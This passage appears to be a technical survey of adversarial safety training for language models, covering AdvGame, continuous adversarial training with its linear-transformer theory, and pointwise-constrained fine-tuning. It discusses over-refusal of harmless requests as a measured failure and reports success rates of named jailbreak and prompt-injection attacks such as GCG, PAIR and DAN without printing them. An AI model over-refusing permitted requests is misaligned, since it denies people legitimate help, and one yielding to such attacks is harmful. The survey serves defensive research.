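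Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their method, AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025, trains two separate language models together. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while preserving its meaning, and the defender answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. A judge compares pairs of answers, and both models learn from its preferences.

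AdvGame rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and for helping with harmless ones. A zero-sum attacker would receive the opposite rewards, so it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects harmless ones. The attacker therefore searches for jailbreaks and also for over-refusals, which R2D2 and CAT do not search for.

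The table gives results in percent before and after training. The first four rows are attack success rates. DAN is a collection of human-written "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, and Arena-Hard tests answer quality.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
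| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, attacks succeeded much less often, and the model lost little utility. On Llama, DAN still succeeded 42% of the time, and the model refused many harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues attribute those refusals to a weaker attacker, which produced too few difficult harmless examples.

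R2D2, whose attacker produces token suffixes, was strong against GCG and weak against PAIR. AdvGame's attacker writes readable text, and its weakest result among the adaptive attacks is against GCG. Each method gives the model better protection against attacks that resemble those used in its training.

How much of the improvement comes from abandoning the zero-sum game is less clear. The main comparison is with Self-RedTeam, a zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. On HarmBench's fixed set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam and 4.7% against Qwen trained with AdvGame. But AdvGame also uses separate models, a different learning algorithm and a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them. A version with the new rewards and separate models, but with scored answers and the older algorithm, lowered the rate only to 14.9%.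 Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from changes other than abandoning the zero-sum game.

A varied supply of rewritten prompts provided much of the protection, and training the attacker to search harder added to it. When Paulus and colleagues taught the attacker only the required format and never rewarded it for successful attacks, the HarmBench rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1%. On WildJailbreak, a larger collection of jailbreaks, it rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. The stronger search takes a lot of compute. AdvGame trained for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, far longer than CAT or CAPO.

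Other researchers still prefer a zero-sum game. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives the attacker and defender opposite rewards and argues that this stabilises training, because no degenerate solution can raise both rewards. *MAGIC* (2026) has the attacker move first and defines the ideal defender as one that gives its best response to every possible attack prompt, rather than only doing well on average over the attacker's usual prompts. This requirement is pointwise, but training can enforce it only on the prompts the attacker generates.

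## Why training on perturbed embeddings protects against hostile text

CAT trains a model on perturbed embeddings that correspond to no text, yet the trained model resists text attacks. The perturbed embeddings do not seem to act as substitutes for other words. When *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) matched perturbed embeddings to the nearest token in the vocabulary, it recovered the original token. By contrast, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that an optimised embedding could disrupt a model, but the nearest real tokens were usually too far from it to have the same effect.

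A small ball around a prompt's embeddings may contain no text except the prompt itself, in which case robustness inside the ball doesn't directly cover any other wording. Xhonneux and colleagues showed by experiment that training on perturbed embeddings still protects against hostile text. Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation, which they prove for a much simpler model.

### A prompt made of numbers

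The theory concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In Fu and Wang's version, a prompt contains $N$ solved examples and a question:

$$(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),\;x_q.$$

Each $x_i$ is a random vector from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and its label is $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The hidden vector $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples and then predict $y_q = w^\top x_q$.

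The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. An embedding matrix $W^E$ first turns each $x$ into $W^E x$. With the starting weights that Fu and Wang assume, the prediction simplifies to

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(W^E x_i)^\top A\,(W^E x_q),$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the attention weights. The model measures how similar the question is to each example, then adds up the labels using those similarities as weights.

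During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of every example by at most $\epsilon$, and the model minimises its expected squared error under the worst shifts. At test time, the adversary instead alters the last $M$ examples before they reach the embedding matrix, moving each by at most $\rho$.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, introduced this kind of test as an analogue of a jailbreak suffix. They represent a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Swapping one token for another moves the list by a distance of exactly $\sqrt2$, so a text attack is a bounded change too. Looking up an embedding means multiplying this list by the embedding matrix. Text attacks therefore change the input to this multiplication, while CAT's perturbations change its output.

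### How the protection arises

Shifting one example's embedding by $\delta_i$ changes the prediction by $y_i\,\delta_i^\top A W^E x_q/N$. The largest possible change is proportional to $\epsilon$ and to the length of the vector $A W^E x_q$, so worst-case training favours weights that keep this vector short. The effect of altering the example itself also depends on this vector, so training against shifted embeddings also makes the model less sensitive to altered inputs.

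The exact worst-case loss is hard to minimise with a formula, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it. For a given embedding matrix, the best attention weights give

$$\hat y = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(W^E x_i)^\top K^{-1}\,W^E\Lambda x_q, \qquad K = t\epsilon^2 I + W^E C\,(W^E)^\top.$$

Here $t=\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the average squared length of an example, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ is a matrix that approaches $\Lambda^2$ as the number of examples grows. The term with $\epsilon^2$ shrinks the prediction towards zero, much as the ridge regression penalty does.

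The effect is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs, $\Lambda = 1$ and a very large number of examples. The embedding matrix is then a single number $s$, and the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}\,w x_q.$$

With $s=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, the model outputs the correct value. With $\epsilon=1$, it outputs half the correct value, but altered examples also have half as much influence. The table shows the expected loss when an attacker can alter every example, where the loss is half the squared error.

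| Attack | Trained with $\epsilon=0$ | Trained with $\epsilon=1$ | Always predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| $\rho=0.5$ | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| $\rho=2$ | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Training on shifted embeddings helps the model against the strong attack but makes it worse in the other two cases. A model that ignored its prompt, much like a language model that refuses everything, would do even better against the strong attack. With more dimensions, partial shrinkage can do better than either extreme.

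### The bound

Fu and Wang's main theorem limits the expected loss under attack. It assumes that the embedding has no more dimensions than the original input:

$$\mathcal R_{\rho,M}(\theta_*) \;\le\; \mathcal O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_1^4+\dots+\sigma_d^4}{\epsilon^4+\sigma_{\min}^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1).$$

The left side is the expected loss of the trained model, with weights $\theta_*$, when an attacker alters the last $M$ of $N$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. The embedding has $d$ dimensions, and $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix after training. They measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The $\mathcal O$ omits constants that depend on the distribution of the examples.

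The training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so if the singular values stay the same, the bound falls as the radius grows. The next table gives the sum of the fourth powers divided by the denominator, for matrices with two singular values.

| Singular values | $\epsilon=0$ | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 82.0 | 4.8 | 0.32 |
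| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The first two matrices have the same average singular value, but the uneven one has a much larger bound because its large singular value raises the numerator and its small one lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang conclude that singular values should be neither too large nor too small. However, the last row shows that shrinking both values lowers the bound further when $\epsilon$ is positive, so the bound depends on their size as well as their evenness.

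The appendix proof shows that the constant term, $\mathcal O(1)$, is $\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda)$. A model that always predicts zero has an expected loss of half that, whatever the attacker does to the examples, so the theorem cannot show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the loss, so the true loss can rise while the bound falls, as happens under the weak attack in the one-dimensional example.

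Training can also weaken this protection by changing the singular values. In one dimension, increasing $s$ always lowers the upper bound that training minimises. With $s=10$ and $\epsilon=1$, the prediction shrinks by only 1%, so most of the protection is gone. Fu and Wang's proof treats a term containing the embedding matrix as a constant, so it finds the best attention weights for a given matrix but not the best matrix.

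The proof also appears to omit a factor of $M$. The combined squared effect of $M$ altered examples can grow with $M^2$, so the term $M\rho^2/N^2$ should be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$. The earlier bound from Fu and colleagues also grows with the square of the number of altered test examples. This correction weakens the guarantee against long suffixes but doesn't affect how it depends on $\epsilon$.

### ER-CAT

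Fu and Wang used the bound to design a new training method, Embedding-Regularized CAT (ER-CAT). It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}(\theta,\alpha)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i(W^E)-\bar\sigma\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on CAT's safety loss, $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is the weight on the new penalty. The penalty is proportional to the variance of the singular values, so it lowers large ones and raises small ones. Measurements during training confirmed this effect, with the average changing by less than 2%. ER-CAT took 9% to 36% longer than CAT, or about 17 to 18 minutes for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

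The researchers tested six models on 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar collection. They submitted each attack prompt five times, used HarmBench's model to judge the responses, and averaged the results. Four of the attacks add a 20-token suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which is different from the prompt-evolving attack of the same name. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, which uses a human-written role-playing prompt.

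Utility is the rate, corrected for length, at which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A score of 50% means equal quality. Each cell below gives the CAT result, then the ER-CAT result, in percent. All columns except the last are attack success rates.

| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | Zhu's AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
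| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 / 16.4 | 14.4 / 16.2 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 7.8 / 16.0 | 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 / 7.6 | 5.0 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 12.2 / 16.2 | 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 13.4 / 4.6 | 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 9.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 45.7 / 29.7 |
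| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 16.8 | 21.2 / 15.4 | 17.8 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 10.4 | 2.6 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT and ER-CAT both greatly reduce attack success rates on most models. GCG succeeded 84.6% of the time on the original Vicuna. But utility also falls, and Mistral's drops from 91.0% to 15.8% with CAT and to 29.1% with ER-CAT.

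ER-CAT has a lower attack success rate than CAT in 18 of the 36 comparisons and a higher one in 13, with five ties. Its best result is on Llama 2, where every attack succeeds less often and utility hardly changes. On Vicuna and Mistral it preserves much more utility, though PAIR's success rate on Vicuna doubles. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT loses 16 points of utility and is more vulnerable to BEAST. Fu and Wang claim a better trade-off overall, but the results support this for only some of the six models.

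With 100 requests, chance could explain many of the smaller differences. The averages also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts on the Vicuna model trained with CAT, but 31% of the attack prompts worked at least once in five attempts.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Fu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, so ER-CAT put a fifth as much weight on the safety loss. That change alone could explain why ER-CAT had higher utility and slightly weaker protection on Vicuna and Mistral, and the results include no run that used $\alpha=0.1$ without the penalty. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hides the effect of $\beta$.

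The cutoffs on CAT's safety losses also affect utility. Fu and Wang relaxed them because the original cutoffs had reduced Vicuna's utility to 23.6%, but on Llama 3.1 CAT had higher utility with the original cutoffs (52.5%) than with the relaxed ones (45.7%). Tests at different radii $\epsilon$ provide the most direct evidence for the new penalty. On Vicuna, CAT's utility fell quickly as $\epsilon$ grew, while ER-CAT lost less utility and stayed about as robust as CAT.

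### From linear transformers to language models

The theorem relies on the effect of a shift being proportional to its size, which is true of the linear transformer but not of real language models. A linear transformer that responds half as strongly to small shifts also responds half as strongly to large ones. A real network can be insensitive to small changes in its embeddings and still react sharply when a token is replaced. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some protection against hostile text, but not a way to predict how much.

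The linear model also ignores the order of its examples because it adds up their contributions. Altering the last $M$ examples has the same effect as altering any other $M$, so the "suffix" in the theorem has no special position. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the order of examples affects the predictions of LLaMa-7B, a real language model. They also object to the training data used in theories of this kind, where models train directly on the regression problems later used to test them, whereas real models learn from ordinary text.

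*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) compares linear transformers with standard ones on the same kind of regression. An attacker who can change one example without limit can provably make the linear model output any chosen number. The same attacks increased the errors of standard transformers but did not produce the chosen number, which suggests that the two kinds of model solve the problem differently. Adversarial training on attacks that altered three examples made the standard transformers considerably more robust to attacks that altered seven.

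Fu and colleagues' version of the theory makes a similar prediction, that training on short suffixes should protect against much longer ones. They tested this on five language models, training with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacking with suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20 tokens reduced GCG's success by at least 30% at every attack length, and the success rates rose and fell roughly as the theory predicts. For BEAST and GCQ, which were not used in training, the predicted pattern appeared on only some models. Training also reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but longer training suffixes gave little extra protection against PAIR.

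Embedding perturbations can protect against hostile text, as CAT's results show, but whether they do depends on the task and on how training uses them. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive inside material that the model reads. It tested six versions of embedding attacks during the training of Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the perturbed vectors at random gaps, between sentences or at the end of the injected text. None of them improved on ordinary preference training with fixed text examples.

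### What a limit on a list of prompts leaves open

The theorem gives worst-case training a guarantee that covers new prompts from the same distribution, with every allowed alteration of their last examples. The guarantee holds only on average over prompts, and it assumes unlimited training data and an exact solution, whereas CAT uses a finite set of harmful requests and ten steps of search.

A pointwise limit on a finite list of prompts gives no comparable guarantee by itself. In the one-dimensional example, the model trained with $\epsilon=0$ has almost no error on unaltered prompts, so it can satisfy a strict limit on every prompt in a list. Yet it is twice as sensitive to altered examples as the model trained with $\epsilon=1$, and adding more unaltered prompts to the list would not reveal the difference. Similarly, keeping a layer's output away from each forbidden concept on one prompt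 does not guarantee any minimum distance on another prompt.

Extending a limit on the loss at a listed prompt to nearby inputs requires a bound on how quickly the loss can change. If the loss at the prompt is at most 0.1 and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the loss at distance $r$ is at most $0.1+Lr$. The limit at the prompt doesn't keep $L$ small, but in the linear model, training on shifted embeddings reduces $L$ directly. A pointwise method could also reduce $L$ by including the perturbations among its points, but it would then need an inner search too.

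## Fine-tuning with a limit on every training prompt

A limit on each training prompt can stop training from neglecting the hardest prompts. Hounie and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by fine-tuning small models with a separate limit for every example and comparing them with models trained under average constraints. They did not search for perturbations, so their experiments show what pointwise constraints achieve without the inner search of worst-case training. Such constraints do not control how a model responds to altered versions of its training prompts.

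In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for the weakness of average constraints, which is that very safe answers make up for harmful ones. They demonstrated it on a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training with a limit on every answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

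### Two limits on refusal

An earlier method, *Feasible Learning* (2025), limited the loss on every training example and had no other objective, so any model that met the limits was as good as any other. Hounie and colleagues add an objective that chooses among those models. In their safety task, they start from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that follows instructions but rarely refuses, and they solve

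$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_H}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\ge p_U \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } D_U, \qquad \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\le p_H \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } D_H.$$

Here $D_U$ contains harmful prompts, $D_H$ contains harmless ones, and $r$ is a standard refusal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero if they are the same. The objective therefore preserves helpfulness, the first limit requires the model to refuse harmful requests, and the second restricts over-refusal.

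Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones, so in practice the limits apply to the average log-probability per token. One limit that the researchers tried for harmful prompts was −0.24, so a typical token of the refusal has a probability of at least 79%. A ten-token refusal at that limit has a total probability of 9%. The limit for harmless prompts was −2, or 14% per token, so a ten-token refusal can have a total probability of at most two in a billion. Neither limit covers refusals that are worded differently, so a model could in principle satisfy the second one and still refuse harmless requests.

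The harmless data were 1,000 long instructions and their answers from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. The harmful data were about 12,000 prompts on violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Hounie and colleagues kept a harmful example only if more than two annotators had judged it and all of them agreed. The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first trained on the Alpaca data.

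### What the squared term does

The ordinary Lagrangian gives a model credit for every unit by which it beats a limit. That is why no multiplier selected model B, the correct choice, in the earlier example of three possible models with a safety limit of 6.

Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian instead. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ exceeds its limit, which is negative if the example is within it. The ordinary Lagrangian adds $\lambda_i v_i$ to the objective, where $\lambda_i$ is the example's multiplier. The augmented version adds

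$$\begin{cases}\lambda_i v_i+\alpha v_i^2 & \text{if } v_i\ge -\lambda_i/(2\alpha),\\[2pt] -\lambda_i^2/(4\alpha) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The squared term penalises large violations heavily, and the second line caps how much a model can lower its score by beating a limit. With $\alpha=1$ and a multiplier of zero, models A, B and C score 9, 3 and 4. B now has the lowest score, which equals the true optimum of 3, so the duality gap has disappeared. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), a review, explains that the augmented Lagrangian closes the gap even in non-convex and discrete problems if $\alpha$ is optimised too.

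A squared penalty without multipliers usually leaves small violations, because the penalty for slightly exceeding a limit is almost zero. Penalising the limited quantity with a fixed weight can also fail. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ limited to at most 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, but no fixed weight $c$ gives this solution when we minimise $\cos x + c\sin x$. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it is at $x=0$, where $\cos x$ is as large as possible.

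The augmented Lagrangian with $\alpha=4$ does find the solution. The table shows the results when the multiplier starts at zero and rises by four times the violation after each round.

| Round | Multiplier | $\sin x$ at the minimum | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.533 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.012 |
| Final value | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0 |

The squared term brings $x$ close to the solution in the first round, and the multiplier then removes the remaining violation.

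*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves a similar result for machine learning with average constraints. Under fairly mild conditions, such as continuous and bounded losses, the gap closes even for non-convex models. The models that training produces also approach a solution that meets the limits, so developers need not average or mix several of them. But the proof assumes that each round minimises the augmented Lagrangian almost exactly, with an error that shrinks to zero.

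The researchers tested the method on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, with limits on how much the predictions could depend on race and gender. When they switched the defendant's gender, the final model trained with the ordinary Lagrangian changed 7.6% of its predictions, compared with 1.5% for the one trained with the augmented Lagrangian. The multipliers also oscillated less during training with the augmented Lagrangian. Choosing at random among several saved versions of the ordinary model gave comparable results, but a developer would have to store and run all of them.

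### The training loop

In the method of Hounie and colleagues, $\alpha$ stays fixed and every training example has its own multiplier. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples, 32 at a time in the safety task. Run the model on them once to compute the objective and each example's violation $v_i$.
2. Add $\eta v_i$ to the multiplier of each example in the batch, where $\eta$ is a step size. If the example is far within its limit, the multiplier falls by $\eta\lambda_i/(2\alpha)$ instead, which keeps it from dropping too fast.
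3. Take one optimisation step on the model's weights to reduce the objective and the penalties for that batch.
4. Move to the next batch. Multipliers of examples outside the current batch stay as they are until those examples come up again.

The theory requires a full minimisation between updates of the multipliers, but this loop takes only a single step. The theory's guarantees therefore don't strictly apply, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

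When the model is updated, an example that exceeds its limit gets a weight of $\lambda_i+2\alpha v_i$. The published settings suggest that most of this weight came from the second part, which comes from the squared term, in the safety task, where $\alpha$ was 1,000, $\eta$ was 1 and training went through the data ten times. If a prompt exceeds its limit by 0.1, the squared term adds 200 to its weight. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ grows by only 0.1 each time the prompt comes up, so it would reach about 1 by the end of training.

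An experiment on search results, described below, supports the same conclusion. Hounie and colleagues varied the step size $\eta$ and measured how highly the model ranked correct passages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the score fell from 0.711 to 0.488 as $\eta$ decreased from 1 to 0.001. With the augmented Lagrangian, it stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, even though the multipliers hardly change at 0.001. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 1,000 also made almost no difference.

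So the benefit seems to come mainly from penalising each example's own violation, and less from adapting its multiplier. This affects what the results imply about fixed penalties. Ramirez and colleagues criticise the common practice of adding a requirement to the objective with a fixed weight, but they exempt classical penalty methods, which add a penalty only when a requirement is violated. With a large $\alpha$ and slowly changing multipliers, the method of Hounie and colleagues is close to a classical penalty method.

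### Relaxing limits that the model cannot meet

Some examples have wrong labels, and some limits conflict with one another. A multiplier on an impossible limit would keep growing and pull the model away from everything else. Hounie and colleagues therefore offer a version that learns how far to relax each limit:

$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(\theta)+\beta u_i^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(\theta)\le\varepsilon+u_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

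The relaxation $u_i$ raises the limit for example $i$ and adds a penalty of $\beta u_i^2$ to the objective. The best relaxation is $u_i=w_i/(2\beta)$, where $w_i$ is the example's weight in the model update. Examples whose limits are easy to satisfy have zero weight and keep their original limits, while difficult ones get looser limits. The earlier three-prompt example had no solution with a limit of 0.81. With $\beta=1$, the relaxation raises the third prompt's limit to about 1.53 and leaves the other two unchanged.

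A large $\beta$ keeps the limits close to their original values, and a small one favours the objective. The formula for $u_i$ turns the relaxation into a slight change to the penalty, so training does not need to store or optimise the relaxations separately.

Relaxing the limits that are hardest to meet is a sensible way to deal with mislabelled data, but it carries a safety risk. A limit can be hard to meet because the prompt's label is wrong or because the reference model is very likely to comply, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. An attacker would look for prompts of the second kind.

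### Violations in the worst cases

Hounie and colleagues compared training with pointwise constraints, a relaxed version of those constraints, an average constraint and a fixed penalty. Besides the safety task, they used two others, training one model to re-rank search results and another to decide when to use software tools. For each task, they measured the objective and the mean violation among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better for both. The ± figures show the spread.

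| Task | Measure | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Worst 5% | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.002 |
| Safety | Objective | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |
| Re-ranking | Worst 5% | 105 ± 10 | 120 ± 23 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Re-ranking | Objective | 33 ± 5 | 42 ± 2 | 8.2 ± 0.02 |
| Tool calling | Worst 5% | 16 ± 5 | 18 ± 2 | 9.4 ± 0.8 |
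| Tool calling | Objective | 8.16 ± 0.04 | 7 ± 1 | 7.5 ± 0.5 |

Pointwise constraints gave the smallest violations in the tail on all three tasks. In the safety task, the difference between 0.31 and 0.09 applies to every token, so it makes a ten-token refusal about nine times as likely.

However, the safety comparison may not use equally strict limits. The average constraint has an objective of 0.38, close to the 0.37 that Hounie and colleagues report elsewhere for the loosest average limit they tried, −0.32. If the table uses that limit, part of the difference in the tail could come from the loose limit rather than the averaging.

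In tool calling, the mean objective is 7.5 with pointwise constraints and 7 with the average constraint. This difference is within the spread between runs, so the two methods are best treated as tied. The paper's summary that pointwise constraints also achieve a lower objective on every task therefore does not hold for tool calling.

### Re-ranking

In the re-ranking task, a small language model scores ten passages for each search query, and only one passage is correct. The constraint requires the correct passage to score higher than each of the others by a set margin. The objective is to rank shorter passages higher, which saves computation if another model then reads them.

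The violations in this task are hard to compare directly because they depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would keep the passages in the same order but make the violations much larger. The pointwise runs required a margin of 1 or 3, while the average-constraint runs required average margins of 50 to 100, which encourages large scores.

Mean reciprocal rank avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the passages. A query contributes 1 if the correct passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The table shows both settings for pointwise constraints, but only the setting with the best mean reciprocal rank for the average constraint and the fixed penalty.

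| Training | Mean reciprocal rank | Average length of top three passages (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.740 | 73.6 |
| Pointwise, margin 3 | 0.743 | 67.0 |
| Pointwise, margin 1 | 0.727 | 62.1 |
| Average constraint | 0.638 | 56.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.619 | 71.5 |

With a margin of 3, the pointwise method shortened the top passages by 9% and ranked the correct ones as well as a model trained only for relevance. The average constraint and the fixed penalty both ranked the correct passages clearly worse at every setting. This is the paper's strongest result, partly because the researchers tried five settings of each alternative.

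They also conclude that neither a tighter average constraint nor a larger fixed penalty removes the large violations. Their detailed results support this for the average constraint, where the mean violation in the worst 5% stayed between 112 and 145 at every setting, but contradict it for the fixed penalty. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 cut that mean from 224 to 21, though it also worsened the objective, which rose from 2.4 to 81.5.

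### Tool calling

In the tool-calling task, a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information or admit that it can't help. Each training example has a preferred response and a rejected one. The constraints set a minimum probability for the preferred response and a maximum for the rejected one, and the objective keeps the model close to its original version. Hounie and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases of each kind that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct.

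On Llama 3.2 1B, the average constraint did well at recognising unanswerable requests (an F1 score of 87.1%) but poorly at asking for missing information (60.2%). The pointwise method scored 79.1% and 77.2% on these two kinds of decision. Across all three kinds, it averaged 78.5%, against 74.8% for the average constraint. CPO, a preference-training method that uses no constraints, did slightly better, averaging 80.1%.

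On xLAM-2, a second model of the same size, the relaxed pointwise method had the highest average, 83.8%, compared with 82.0% for the average constraint. The task is unrelated to jailbreaks, but pointwise constraints evened out the model's performance, as they did in the three-prompt example.

### Refusals and helpfulness

Safety developers care less about the violations than about whether the model refuses harmful requests and remains useful. Hounie and colleagues measured refusals on 600 harmful BeaverTails prompts not used in training. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with the reference model's answers. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. A separate model judged whether answers to prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, were harmless. The first column gives the limit on the average log-probability per token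 or the value of $\beta$. Safe-DPO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and is shown at the setting with the most refusals.

| Training | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | Refusals (%) | Judged harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| Safe-DPO | 2.69 | 15.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Average, −0.32 | 0.34 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 56.8 |
| Average, −0.28 | 0.41 | 44.2 | 70.0 | 88.0 |
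| Average, −0.24 | 0.17 | 41.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Pointwise | 0.15 | 45.0 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Relaxed, $\beta=20$ | 0.10 | 46.8 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| Relaxed, $\beta=10$ | 0.09 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Relaxed, $\beta=5$ | 0.09 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 45.8 |

The pointwise model refused practically every held-out harmful prompt (100% after rounding), and its win rate fell by 5 points. A strict enough average constraint reached the same refusal rate, but the win rate fell by about 9 points, so the pointwise method preserved more helpfulness. Tightening the average limit worked in this task, although it had not worked in re-ranking.

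The advantage in helpfulness is also less certain than it looks. The two win rates differ by 3.8 points and have no error ranges, and chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Hounie and colleagues attribute the average constraint's loss to a much larger KL divergence, but the table above shows 0.17 against 0.15. In another table, the same average limit has a KL divergence of 5 and a harmless rate of 78%, with a spread of 30 points. Those figures would fit their explanation and would also mean that the average constraint gives unreliable results, but they are hard to reconcile with the table above.

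Relaxing the limits with $\beta=5$ restored the model's helpfulness to that of the reference model, but the relaxed model refused only a fifth of the harmful prompts. With $\beta=20$, the relaxed model had a higher refusal rate and a higher win rate than the model with an average limit of −0.28. But it scored lower with the harmlessness judge, 76.6% to 88.0%, so relaxation outperformed the average constraint only on some measures.

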